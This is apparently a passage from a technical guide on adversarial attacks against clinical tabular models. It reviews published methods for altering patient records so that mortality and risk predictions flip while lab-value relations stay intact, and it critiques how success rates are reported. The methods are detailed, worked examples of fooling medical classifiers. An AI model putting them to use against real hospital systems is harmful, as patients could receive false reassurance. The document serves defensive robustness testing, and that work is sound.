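In the study that compared a photograph of a koala with a diabetes record, He and colleagues ran five attacks on data with eight numerical features for each of 768 people. The attacks changed between 7.4 and 8 features on average, excluding one combination of attack and model that rarely worked. The table shows how three of the attacks, C&W, DeepFool and LowProFool, changed the record of one person without diabetes. All three look for a small change that alters the prediction, with no fixed limit on its size.

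| | Original | C&W | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, two-hour test (mg/dL) | 86 | 136 | 160 | 199 |
| Insulin, two-hour test (mIU/L) | 71 | 69 | 51 | 31 |
| Body mass index | 30.2 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 67.1 |
| Skinfold thickness (mm) | 28 | 29 | 30 | 33 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 68 | 64 | 62 | 56 |
| Age | 24 | 24 | 33 | 42 |

LowProFool more than doubles the body mass index but thickens the fold of skin and fat on the upper arm by less than 5 mm. It also more than doubles glucose and cuts insulin by over half, although glucose normally stimulates insulin release. Some people with diabetes do have high glucose and little insulin, so the record is improbable but not impossible. The target was a logistic regression, a linear model, and DeepFool changes the features of such a model according to their weights. The target therefore seems to have a positive weight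 for glucose and a negative one for insulin, much like the weights (3, −2).

He et al. checked the diabetes records for unrealistic values but not for whether the values were consistent with each other. They did check the relation between age and age group in a criminal-justice dataset, where DeepFool changed a person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "Greater than 45".

For the diabetes record, the label is an even bigger problem than the relations between measurements. The LowProFool version describes a 42-year-old with extreme obesity and a glucose level 1 mg/dL below the threshold for diabetes. Predicting diabetes for this person is not an error. The C&W version is milder, but its body mass index is still 13 points higher than the original's, so a higher predicted risk is appropriate.

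The success rates are also easy to misread. The five attacks succeeded on 75% to 78% of the diabetes records against the logistic regression, which had an ordinary accuracy of 76.6%. He and colleagues counted every altered record with a wrong final prediction as a success, apparently including records that the model had already misclassified. With only two outcomes, an attack that reverses every prediction also corrects the model's mistakes, so its success rate equals the model's original accuracy. The attacks therefore probably reversed nearly every prediction. On the breast cancer data, the best attacks on the same type of model had a success rate of 98.4%, close to the model's accuracy of 98.2%.

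He and colleagues also report the Mahalanobis length of the changes, which should show whether the attacks went against the correlations. The reported figures are smaller than the study's own definitions allow. With eight features, this length must be at least one-eighth of the sum of the standardised changes. For one of the attacks that sum is 1.69, so the length should be at least 0.21, but the reported value is 0.14. Unless the two calculations used different reference data, at least one is wrong, and the figures are not reliable enough for a tester to use in setting a limit.

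The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) deliberately breaks the correlations between features. It replaces some of a record's features with random draws, each from that feature's own distribution in the dataset. It repeats this up to 100 times and stops as soon as the prediction changes. Each feature's overall distribution stays nearly the same, while the correlations between the shuffled features shrink towards zero.

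One of their six tests used a neural network that predicts death in intensive care from 153 MIMIC-IV inputs, based on 57,712 stays. They shuffled between 1 and 33 of the continuous inputs. In all six tests, the attack fooled the model more often when they shuffled more inputs.

Preserving each measurement's distribution doesn't make the combinations realistic. The inputs include separate systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressures, and the mean must lie between the other two. Suppose the three average 120, 60 and 80 mmHg, with standard deviations of 15, 10 and 10. If the attack draws all three independently, about 9% of the records will have a mean outside that range, even before it selects the draws that fool the model. The inputs also include the volume of each breath, the number of breaths per minute and the total volume breathed per minute. The total is approximately the product of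 the other two, but independent draws will rarely satisfy that relationship.

Allowing 100 attempts also makes the success rate hard to interpret. If each random draw had a 2% chance of changing the prediction, the attack would succeed for 87% of patients. Once the attack has shuffled all 33 features, they contain no information about the original patient. The diagnoses, drugs and other inputs still do, but there is little reason to expect the original outcome to be right for the new combination. Of the three studies, this one gives the weakest grounds for counting a changed prediction as an error.

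The shuffle is more useful for measuring how much a model relies on correlations, which is closer to what Flek and colleagues intended. They also added the shuffled records, with their original labels, to a training set of only 9,198 real records. The model became slightly better at ranking patients by risk from unaltered records. Flek and colleagues take this as support for making networks take correlations into account, but adding records from LowProFool, which does not target correlations, worked better on the same data.

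### How much of the literature considers relations

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, using titles and abstracts to identify what each one focused on. The most common practical concern was feasibility, or whether an altered record obeys the rules of its field, which was the focus of 23 studies. Only one study focused on plausibility, or whether the record would look realistic to an expert. Some of the 23 may not preserve relations between features, because feasibility also covers fixed features and permitted ranges. Other studies could preserve these relations without mentioning them in their abstracts.

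The review does not list medicine as an application area. It classes 24 studies as general, 19 as cybersecurity, 5 as finance and 5 as other areas such as access control and online advertising. Some of the general studies used medical data, including Mathov and colleagues' work on intensive-care records. The database search required the phrase "tabular data", so it could easily miss clinical work like that of Sun and colleagues, who describe their data as medical records.

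The 53 studies contain 61 attacks, 19 of which rely mainly on gradients. Thirteen of those 19 adapt methods designed for images, usually with an added step or penalty to make the altered record follow certain rules. Such an attack suits a clinical model only if those rules include the relations between lab values. A tester who wants to add these relations will often have to rewrite the attack from its description, since only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code.

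## Generating test inputs that keep the relations

A team testing its own model can build the relations into an attack at several points. It can let the attack change a few measured values and recalculate everything that depends on them. It can also reshape the limit on the size of a change, penalise broken relations during the search, or repair the record at the end. Any of these can miss an attack that exists, which makes the model look safer than it is.

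### Recalculating the derived values

If the software recalculates MCHC whenever the attack changes haemoglobin, no step can break the formula. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, built a general method for neural networks on this idea. The tester sorts dependent features into families and picks one feature in each as its representative. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate how the model's score changes with each feature that the attacker can alter, and find the feature with the largest gradient.
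2. If that feature belongs to a family, move the family's representative in the direction that lowers the score and recalculate the other members.
3. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the step and try again.
4. Stop when the prediction changes or the iterations run out.

The objective is to

minimise Z₁(x + δ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d_max and x + δ feasible

where Z₁ is the network's raw score for the class that the attacker wants to escape (death, for a patient who died). "Feasible" means that some set of raw data could produce the record. A second version minimises ‖δ‖₂ + c × max(0, Z₁(x + δ)), which favours small changes, and the constant c sets how much fooling the model counts.

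The link to raw data is useful for summary features. Suppose a patient has four glucose readings with a mean of 8 mmol/L, a minimum of 6 and a maximum of 11. If the attacker adds a fifth reading of 4, the count becomes 5, the mean 7.2 and the minimum 4. The summaries stay consistent because they are all computed from the same list of readings.

In an invented blood-count example, a patient who died had a haemoglobin of 96 g/L, a haematocrit of 0.300 and an MCHC of 320 g/L. A linear model gives this patient a score of 0.40 and predicts death for any score above zero. Raising haemoglobin by one standard deviation (20 g/L) lowers the score by 0.5, and raising MCHC by one standard deviation (10 g/L) lowers it by 0.3. Haematocrit, with a standard deviation of 0.06, has no direct effect. The tester limits the Euclidean length of the change to 1.5 standard deviations, makes haemoglobin the representative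 and holds haematocrit fixed.

| Change to haemoglobin (g/L) | Haemoglobin (g/L) | Recalculated MCHC (g/L) | Size of change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 320 | 0 | 0.40 |
| +16 | 112 | 373 | 5.39 | −1.60 |
| +8 | 104 | 347 | 2.70 | −0.60 |
| +4 | 100 | 333 | 1.35 | −0.10 |

The first two attempts make the model misclassify the input but exceed the limit, so the program halves the step after each one. The third succeeds by raising haemoglobin only 4 g/L. Most of the fall in the score comes from MCHC, which changes by 1.33 standard deviations when haemoglobin changes by 0.2.

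FENCE can step in the wrong direction because it uses only the representative's own gradient. Suppose a higher MCHC raised the score by 0.3 instead of lowering it. The program would still raise haemoglobin, and the score would increase to 0.70. A tester can avoid this by calculating the gradient through the formula, so that it includes the effect on MCHC. One standard deviation of haemoglobin then changes the score by −0.5 + 6.67 × 0.3 = +1.5, and the program correctly lowers haemoglobin.

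The choice of family also restricts which attacks can be found. Raising haemoglobin and haematocrit by 20% each would describe a patient with more red cells of the same kind. That change has a size of 1.39 and brings the score to −0.08, but a program that holds haematocrit fixed will never generate it. Recalculation preserves the relations the tester built in, but it may miss the strongest attack.

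Chernikova and Oprea mention correlated blood tests as an example of dependent data, but they ran their experiments on botnet traffic and malicious web domains. In the botnet experiment, their attack fooled the detector 99% of the time at a distance of 16. One successful attack needed only 12 extra network connections.

### Shaping the limit with the covariance matrix

Creatinine and urea have no formula connecting them, so there is nothing to recalculate. Erdemir and colleagues instead limit the attack by the correlations in the data. Their attacker tries to

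maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the model's loss and Ω is a matrix chosen so that ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹. This makes ‖Ωδ‖₂ the Mahalanobis length of the change. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step. If the change is now too long, the program multiplies it by ε ÷ ‖Ωδ‖₂ to bring it back to the limit.

That multiplication shortens the change but keeps its direction, so the search can fall well short of the worst case. In the earlier linear model, with weights of (3, −2) and a correlation of 0.9, a search that starts from the original record takes every step along (3, −2). It changes the score by 1.16ε, although the limit allows 1.48ε. With weights of (3, 2), it reaches 3.82ε out of a possible 4.88ε. In both cases, the attack finds only 78% of the largest possible change. Multiplying the gradient by Σ before each step corrects the direction for a linear model and is sensible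 for other models too.

The tester must also decide which patients' records to use to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. Erdemir and colleagues tried all the training records and, separately, only those in the class the attacker wants the model to predict. For Windows malware, using only that class usually came closest to the results of an expert who knew which features an attacker could change. For a patient who died, this would mean estimating Σ from survivors. Mathov and colleagues' definition of consistency instead favors using other patients who died, because it compares the altered record with theirs. A tester who wants the original label to still fit the altered record should estimate Σ from patients with that label, even if the attack becomes weaker.

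A covariance limit does not guarantee that exact relations hold. Changes that break the MCHC formula count more heavily toward the limit, but they can still fall within it. The limit also applies to the change, not the finished record, so the tester still has to compare that record with those of real patients. Erdemir and colleagues used their limit to generate records for adversarial training and tested it on malware, credit and spam data.

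### Penalties and genetic search

Some lists contain dozens of overlapping rules, which makes it awkward to sort the features into families. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves away from satisfying it.

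| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Direct bilirubin ≤ total bilirubin | Direct minus total, or zero if that is negative |
| MCHC = haemoglobin ÷ haematocrit | Absolute difference between the two sides |
| Rule A and rule B | Sum of their penalties |
| Rule A or rule B | The smaller of their penalties |

The attack, called C-PGD, then looks for the change that will

maximise ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

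where h is the model and Σ here means a sum over all the rules. Differences in units can distort this total just as they distort distances, so the tester should divide each penalty by the rule's tolerance or by the spread of the values.

The first version performed badly. On credit data, 61.7% of its attacks produced a record that satisfied the rules and 22.0% fooled the neural network, but only 9.9% did both. The penalty and the loss often conflict, so a tester can't judge such an attack from the two rates separately.

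*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the search with a method called CAPGD. CAPGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It carries over part of the previous step to help it keep moving in a useful direction, and it runs once from the original record and once from a random record nearby. After each step, it repairs any feature defined by an equation by setting it to the required value. This repair lowered one credit network's accuracy under attack from 38.3% to 27.1%. It made almost no difference on phishing or intensive-care data, probably because their rules contain few equations, whereas blood counts contain several.

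A simplified run on the invented patient shows how the penalty and the repair work together. It has one penalty, the MCHC mismatch divided by 10 g/L, and leaves out the random start and the carried-over steps.

| Stage | Haemoglobin (g/L) | Haematocrit | Recorded MCHC (g/L) | Haemoglobin ÷ haematocrit (g/L) | Size of change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 0.300 | 320 | 320 | 0 | 0.40 |
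| Step of length 1 | 113.2 | 0.300 | 325 | 377 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Step of length 0.5 | 106.9 | 0.323 | 326 | 331 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Repair of MCHC | 106.9 | 0.323 | 331 | 331 | 1.27 | −0.20 |

The original record has no penalty, so only the model determines the first step. That step fools the model but leaves MCHC wrong by 52 g/L. The penalty then dominates the second step, which lowers haemoglobin and raises haematocrit, even though haematocrit has no direct effect on the score. The remaining mismatch of 5 g/L is too large to be explained by rounding, and the repair removes it. The finished record still fools the model and is within the limit.

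Repairing the record right after the first step would have raised MCHC to 377 g/L and put the change far over the size limit. This can happen in CAPGD because it repairs the record after enforcing the limit, so the program has to check the size again before it counts a success.

Tree models supply no gradients, so Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 study also introduced a genetic algorithm, MoEvA2 (MOEVA in the later work). It needs only the model's predicted probabilities and tries to minimise three quantities at once:

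- the probability that the model gives to the correct class, which must fall below the decision threshold;
- the distance from the original record, which must be at most ε;
- the total penalty, which must reach zero.

The search begins with many copies of the original record, because that record already satisfies the rules. In each generation, the program combines pairs of records, randomly changes some of the features that are allowed to vary, and keeps the records with the best trade-offs between the three quantities. In the 2024 experiments, the search ran for 100 generations with 100 new records in each, or about 10,000 candidates per original record.

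The genetic search succeeded 97.5% of the time on the same credit network where C-PGD succeeded 9.9%. It also succeeded on 41.5% of records against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Simonetto and colleagues used only financial and security data in that study.

The 2024 combination, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Across four datasets, including intensive-care records, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where MOEVA and another search method failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where the other two failed. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. An attack counts as a success only if the final record satisfies every listed rule, stays within the size limit and receives the wrong prediction. A failure may only mean that the search was too short.

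### Repairing the record with a solver

A constraint solver finds values that satisfy logical and arithmetic rules, or reports that none exist. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, first looks for a record that the model misclassifies, then uses a solver to adjust that record to satisfy rules mined from the data. Its objective is the usual one for an attack, f(x + δ) ≠ y with δ within a size limit, plus the condition that x + δ satisfies the rules.

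The first stage, TabPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to data with both numeric and categorical features. It scales each step to the feature's range, so haematocrit and haemoglobin move by comparable amounts. It rounds whole-number features during the search. For a category such as admission type, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and picks the option with the best total. An optional extension alters fewer features. After running TabPGD, it estimates how much each change contributed, freezes the least useful feature at its original value and runs TabPGD again.

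The solver then makes the repair while changing as few features as possible. It keeps most of the record fixed and frees the features that appear in the fewest rules, because changing them is least likely to break another rule. A binary search finds the smallest number of free features that allows a solution, up to half of all features.

Which feature the solver changes can decide whether the attack survives. The invented patient after the first penalty-method step has a haemoglobin of 113.2, a haematocrit of 0.300 and an MCHC of 325. A solver could restore the formula in three ways:

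| Value that changes | New value | Size of change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCHC | 377 g/L | 5.79 | −1.75 | Exceeds the limit |
| Haemoglobin | 97.5 g/L | 0.52 | 0.21 | No longer fools the model |
| Haematocrit | 0.348 | 1.28 | −0.18 | Succeeds |

A solver given only the rules does not favor records that also fool the model. Simonetto and colleagues ran into this problem in a 2021 study when they used a solver to repair records produced by ordinary gradient attacks. On the credit network, none of the repaired records both satisfied the rules and fooled the model.

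CaFA does better partly because its records need less repair. In a phishing test with a different type of mined rule, 77.7% of its records fooled the model and satisfied the rules before the solver repaired them, and 87.6% did afterwards. With ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 3.3% and 67.1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to handling each type of feature properly and repairing as few features as possible.

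In the experiments, altering fewer features also helped records satisfy the rules, even without a solver. This may not hold for blood counts, where changing haemoglobin alone breaks two formulas. The experiments used data on phishing, bank customers and income, and the attack supports only neural networks. Clinical formulas could also slow the solver down. Multiplying through by haematocrit turns the MCHC formula into a simple product, but the logarithm in the pH formula is harder for the solver to handle, so a tester would do better to recalculate pH separately.

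### Diagnosis codes

A diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so an attack can't raise it slightly and measure the effect. The distance between records is also unclear, because replacing one sedative with another and adding a heart attack diagnosis may both change a single code. Codes also aren't related by arithmetic. Some are alternatives, some usually occur together, and others should appear with a matching drug or test result.

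*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that predict the time until patients develop acute kidney injury. The attacker needs only the model's predictions and can remove, add or replace diagnosis and drug codes.

A new code must share a parent with an existing code in the standard hierarchy of diagnoses or drugs, and it must occur in more than 75% of the cases where the existing code does. The second condition matters because codes from the same group can conflict. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes are close in the hierarchy but almost never appear together. Closed and open hip fractures can also conflict, although a patient who had broken both hips could have both.

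The program scores each possible removal or addition as

h = ΔF × e^(λS)

where ΔF is the change in the predicted time, S is the similarity between the original and altered histories, and λ sets how much similarity matters. It tries the highest-scoring changes first and keeps those that move the prediction the right way. When it considers removing a code, it also tries replacing it with a related one. It stops when it reaches the target prediction, fails if the similarity can't stay at or above 0.90, and otherwise continues until it runs out of changes.

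In one case, the attack removed two codes, replaced four and added five in a patient record with 44 codes. This cut the predicted time by 28%, while the altered record kept a similarity of 0.96 to the original. One replacement swapped a code for barbiturates with one for benzodiazepines, another group of sedatives.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used the records of 77,809 patients and attacked the records of 3,549 of them. One model correctly ordered 71% of comparable pairs of patients by time to kidney injury before the attack and 8% after it. Random changes reduced the figure only to 64%. These results describe an extreme case in which the attacker can edit every patient's record and knows the correct order.

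It's less clear that the altered histories are medically consistent. The similarity score comes from a neural network trained to predict survival, so it may ignore differences a doctor would notice. Removing a code requires no check on related codes, so a diabetes diagnosis could disappear while the insulin prescription remains. The rules also don't connect codes with lab values. A team testing a model that reads both would need to add those relations.

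Heart attack was the most frequently added diagnosis, in 12.4% of attacks, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research linking it to a 2.6-fold higher risk of acute kidney injury. If the patient really had a heart attack, the new prediction of an earlier injury could be correct. A tester should therefore separate substitutions that leave the expected outcome roughly the same from additions of serious new diseases.

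### Common failures

An attack can satisfy every listed rule and still break others. Suppose the invented patient also has 3.33 × 10¹² red cells per litre, a mean cell volume of 90 fL and 28.8 pg of haemoglobin per cell. The recalculation example raised haemoglobin to 100 g/L, which implies 30.0 pg per cell instead of 28.8. The penalty example raised haematocrit to 0.323, which implies a cell volume of 97 fL instead of 90. Both records are impossible, but they count as valid if the list contains only the MCHC formula. A tester can estimate the size of this problem by leaving a few known relations out of the attack and counting how many "valid" records break them. The tester can then add those relations to the list and run the attack again.

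Rounding values only after the search ends can invalidate an attack. Suppose the laboratory reports haematocrit to the nearest whole percentage. The penalty example's final record becomes a haemoglobin of 107 g/L, a haematocrit of 32% and a recalculated MCHC of 334 g/L. The model still misclassifies it, but the change is now 1.54 standard deviations, just over the limit. The problem is worse for yes/no fields. If an attack changes the prediction by moving dialysis from 0 to 0.4, rounding it back to 0 removes the change. The program should round measured values during the search, recalculate the derived ones and query the model again before counting a success.

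The most misleading failure is mistaking a weak search for a robust model. On botnet data, CAPGD left the accuracy of a network called RLN unchanged at 97.8%. CAA lowered it to 94.0% with 100 generations of genetic search, to below 40% with 200, and to zero with 1,000. Allowing larger changes or more gradient steps made little difference. Two other networks stayed at about 95% even after 1,000 generations, but a different search might still succeed against them.

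Testing with a single search setting is therefore not enough to call a model robust. The tester should increase the number of iterations until the success rate levels off, use several random starts and try at least two different methods. It also helps to attack a deliberately fragile model, such as one with large opposite weights on creatinine and urea. If the attack can't break that model, its failure against the hospital's model is very weak evidence of robustness.

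### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on the relations and on whether the team can get gradients from the model. Tree models don't supply them, and a team that can only submit records and see probabilities can't get them even from a neural network.

| Relations to keep | Gradients available | No gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A few formulas | Recalculate derived values and take gradients through the formulas | Genetic search over the measured values, recalculating the rest each time |
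| Many rules, including inequalities | CAPGD, then MOEVA on the remaining records (CAA) | MOEVA |
| Mined rules and many categories | CaFA | MOEVA with a penalty for each mined rule |
| Correlations without a formula | Covariance limit, with gradients multiplied by Σ | Genetic search with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance |
| Diagnosis codes | Search over related codes, as in SurvAttack | The same |

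Most clinical models will need a combination of methods. For the hypothetical hospital's mortality model, the program could recalculate body mass index and MCHC, penalise any other broken rules, and run separately with dialysis set to yes and to no. Recalculation should come first because each formula it handles leaves fewer rules for the search to satisfy. The tester can then compare the finished records with those of real patients who had the same outcome.

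A direct genetic search is usually a better test of a tree model than attacks transferred from a substitute neural network, because many such attacks failed in Mathov and colleagues' experiment.

Published evidence for clinical use is thin, since only CAA and SurvAttack, of the methods here, were tested on patient records. FENCE, Erdemir and colleagues' covariance limit and CaFA may also work well on lab values, but a team using them should first check that they can cause errors in a simple clinical model with a known weakness.

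The team should also vary what the attacker knows. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes ten scenarios, which combine five levels of access to the model and its training data with whether the attacker knows the rules. A team testing its own model can start with full access and the complete list of rules, since the attack is most likely to succeed under these conditions. It can then run the attack without the rules while still rejecting any record that breaks them. If the success rate falls sharply, the model's apparent safety depends on the hospital running those checks.

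## Measuring and reporting what still succeeds on clinical models

Suppose a mortality model makes the right prediction for 1,000 patients. An unrestricted attack flips 900 of the predictions, but only 120 of the altered records satisfy the relations between measurements that the tester listed. A second attack, constrained by those relations from the start of its search, flips 350. The tester could therefore report a success rate of 90%, 12% or 35%.

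The 90% includes 780 records that break a relation. Nobody could produce them by treating a patient or swapping a blood sample, and a hospital that checked the relations would reject them. For that hospital, 90% greatly overstates the risk. That figure would be right only if the attacker could edit any entry and nobody checked the result.

The 12% understates the risk because the first attack did not require changes to satisfy the relations. It used whichever change flipped each prediction, and 120 of those changes happened to be valid. For many of the other patients, a different change might have flipped the prediction without breaking a relation.

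The 35% is the valid success rate of the second attack:

valid success rate = valid records with a wrong prediction ÷ records attacked

Here, a valid record satisfies every listed relation and stays within the size limit. This figure is the most useful of the three, but it could be too low, because a better search might succeed on more patients. If the second attack failed on 40 of the first attack's 120 valid successes, the tester already knows of 390 vulnerable patients, or 39%. The figure could also be too high, because if the list omits a relation, some of the 350 records may describe impossible patients.

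An overall rate can also hide a difference between outcomes. If the 350 successes include 70 patients who died, the attack succeeded for 87.5% of the patients who died but only 30.4% of the survivors. A hospital worried about false reassurance needs the rate for patients who died.

Some studies instead report robust accuracy, the share of all test patients for whom the model is still right after the attack. Suppose the 1,000 patients came from a test set of 1,250, so the model was originally right for 80%. After the second attack it is right for 650, or 52%. The valid success rate is then

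(80 − 52) ÷ 80 = 35%

Without the original accuracy of 80%, a reader couldn't tell whether a robust accuracy of 52% came from a strong attack on a good model or a weak attack on a poor one.

### Three studies of the same patients

Much of the clinical evidence comes from one set of intensive-care records, released for the 2020 WiDS Datathon, a data-science competition. Mathov and colleagues, Simonetto and colleagues, and Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, all attacked models that use these records to predict death. Their success rates are not comparable because the studies differed in nearly every other respect.

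| | Mathov and colleagues | Itzhakev and colleagues | Simonetto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 126 | 74 | 186 |
| Patients attacked | 500 | 1,000, half of whom died | Only patients who died |
| Models | A neural network, then three tree-based models | Four tree-based models | Five neural networks |
| Relations enforced | None between features, only ranges and types | Regression resets four dependent features | 30 linear relations |
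| Features changed | 3.5 on average | Varied widely with the attack | No limit on the number |
| Success rate | 94.4% on the neural network | 8.2% to 99.9% | 18% to 93%, counting only valid records |

### Attacking through a learned summary

Mathov and colleagues wanted to preserve correlations without having to list them. They first trained an embedding, a neural network that turns each record into 20 numbers and places patients with the same outcome close together. A small classifier then predicts death from the 20 numbers. The attack works on the two together:

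1. Choose the changeable feature with the largest effect on the prediction, skipping any already chosen.
2. Adjust all the chosen features to make the prediction worse while keeping the 20 numbers close to their original values.
3. Return each feature to its permitted range or category.
4. Stop when the prediction flips or no changeable features remain.

Most successful attacks changed only one or two features. On average, they changed 1.8 of the 21 categorical features and 1.6 of the 105 numeric ones.

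The attack tries to keep the altered record's embedding close to the original's, in the hope that this also preserves the correlations between measurements. But the embedding is trained to separate deaths from survivors, so it may lose any relation that doesn't help with that. It also has only 20 numbers, too few to register every change to the 45 changeable features. If we treat those features as continuous, a small change can go in 45 independent directions, and at least 25 of these leave all 20 numbers the same. A change could therefore break the MCHC formula without increasing the embedding distance.

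The 94.4% rate applies only to the attacker's own neural network. If the lower rates for the tree-based models are shares of the attacks that fooled the neural network, the untuned attack fooled those models for about 19% to 25% of the 500 patients.

It is also unclear whether the attack caused false alarms or missed deaths. About 92% of patients in the dataset survived. If the 500 patients had the same mix, roughly 460 were survivors, and the attack could have a 92% success rate without causing any missed deaths.

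Mathov and colleagues show that changing very few entries can often flip a neural network's prediction of death. They also conclude that models trained on tabular data are "equally susceptible" to attack as those trained on images, but all three of their datasets were tabular, so they had no image model for comparison. They did not evaluate whether their attacks preserved the correlations, so no one can calculate a valid success rate.

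### Predicting the dependent features

Itzhakev and colleagues account for some of the relations by training a separate regression model to predict each of four dependent features from the rest of the record. When the attack changes a record, the models supply new values for these four features. Two are the day's highest and lowest mean blood pressure, measured inside an artery. The other two are the diagnosis and the affected body system, as coded by APACHE, which scores how ill intensive-care patients are.

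This is useful when a relation exists but the tester doesn't know the formula, or when the dataset lacks some of the formula's inputs. It has several weaknesses, though:

- A regression predicts a typical value, while real patients vary. In the earlier example, patients with a creatinine 1.5 standard deviations above average had urea values that varied around 1.35. A good regression would give every one of them 1.35, so the attack could never try a urea of 1.0 or 1.8, although both are common.
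- The method assumes that the dependent features do not depend on each other. But the lowest pressure can't exceed the highest, and two separate predictions could break that rule. Itzhakev and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution for mutual dependence. It is common in blood tests, where any two of haemoglobin, haematocrit and MCHC determine the third.
- Diagnosis codes are labels. If half of similar patients have code 200 and half have code 400, a regression may predict 300, which could stand for an unrelated disease.

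The regression models also cover only four features. The original data include height, weight and body mass index, as well as APACHE's predicted probability of death. Itzhakev and colleagues used the body mass index formula to fill in missing values, but none of the regression models covers body mass index or the APACHE probability. If the attack could change either one independently of the other features, it could produce an impossible record. Before the attack, the researchers also kept only one feature from any group with correlations above 0.9, which removed some relations between features.

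The choice of patients was better because both the target model and the attacker's substitute had classified every record correctly before the attack, and deaths and survivals were equally common. The results depended mainly on how often the attacker could query the target.

| Attack | Average queries per record | Success rate across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | About 900 to 3,500 | 98.6% to 99.9% |
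| HopSkipJump | About 120,000 | 97.9% to 99.2% |
| Transfer from a substitute model, random features | 1 | 8.2% to 21.4% |
| Transfer from a substitute model, important features | 1 | 16.1% to 48.9% |

Attacks like those behind the first two rates typically start with a heavily altered record that the model already gets wrong, then bring it as close to the original as they can. Itzhakev and colleagues counted a success whenever the final record fooled the model, so a rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. These attacks changed significantly more features than the transfer attacks did. On a separate dataset of Twitter users, they changed about 103 of 115 features, compared with about seven for the transfer attacks. An anomaly detector also flagged nearly all the boundary attack's intensive-care records, so many of its successes probably described very unusual patients.

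The transfer rates are closer to what an outsider might achieve, but they may be too high. Itzhakev and colleagues duplicated the records of patients who died, to balance the outcomes, before splitting the training data between the target and substitute models. Copies of the same records therefore probably ended up in both models' training sets, although the attacker was supposed to have no access to the target's training data.

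The study does not report how many successful records satisfied a list of relations, so neither 99.9% nor 8.2% is a valid success rate.

### Searching within the relations

The result closest to the 35% in the opening example comes from Simonetto and colleagues. Their attack, CAA, combines a gradient search with a genetic search, and they count a success only if the final record satisfies all 30 relations. They attacked the records of patients who died and whose deaths the model had predicted, so every success is a false reassurance. They limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5.

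The table converts the reported robust accuracy into valid success rates. LowProFool and BF*, a search attack, do not account for the relations.

| Neural network | Deaths predicted before the attack | LowProFool | BF* | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| STG | 77.6% | 0% | under 1% | 18% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 0% | 8% | 93% |

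A tester who used only LowProFool would have concluded that all five networks were safe. LowProFool may have fooled some models and still scored zero, because the scoring counts an invalid record as a failed attack. Its zeros are a more extreme version of the 12% in the opening example. BF* took almost three hours to reach 8% on TabNet, while CAA reached 93% in 25 seconds.

The networks were almost equally good at ordinary prediction. Given one patient who died and one who survived, each assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 87% of the time. A hospital choosing between them on that basis could easily pick TabNet, which was by far the easiest to attack.

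The success rate also depends on the details of the search. The gradient part of CAA, used alone on TabNet, had a valid success rate of 87%. Removing its adaptive step size lowered the rate to 47%. The model, the relations and the size limit were the same in both tests, so the drop came only from the weaker search.

Changing the size limit had an even larger effect on most of the networks:

| Size limit | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
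|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 21% | 30% | 18% | 93% |
| 1 | 70% | 46% | 62% | 35% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 97% | 88% | 90% | 93% |

At a limit of 5, the 30 relations prevented very few attacks. But with changes that large, some altered records may describe patients who would be expected to survive, and the changed prediction would then be correct. TabNet's fall from 98% to 93% shows that the search misses some attacks, since any change allowed at a limit of 1 is also allowed at 5.

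It is hard to say whether a change of 0.5 is small for a patient. If each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 could move one lab value across half its range, which would be 75 g/L for haemoglobin with a range of 50 to 200 g/L. A tester should report the typical change in each feature's ordinary units so that a clinician can judge it.

A record also counts as "valid" if it satisfies only the 30 linear relations, which cannot include the nonlinear formula for body mass index. Unless the attack held height, weight and body mass index fixed, some of its successful records may have described impossible patients.

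### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. Simonetto and colleagues generated these records with projected gradient descent and then attacked the retrained networks with CAA. The table combines their results with the ordinary accuracy figures from their benchmark. Each cell shows the figure for ordinary training first, then adversarial training.

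| Neural network | Right for all patients, before attack | Deaths predicted, before attack | Valid success rate of CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 81.0% → 79.4% | 75.5% → 77.3% | 39% → 16% |
| RLN | 79.6% → 78.9% | 77.5% → 78.0% | 21% → 15% |
| VIME | 82.3% → 81.7% | 72.3% → 72.1% | 30% → 28% |
| STG | 78.2% → 87.5% | 77.6% → 62.6% | 18% → 28% |
| TabNet | 77.7% → 10.4% | 79.7% → 98.4% | 93% → 41% |

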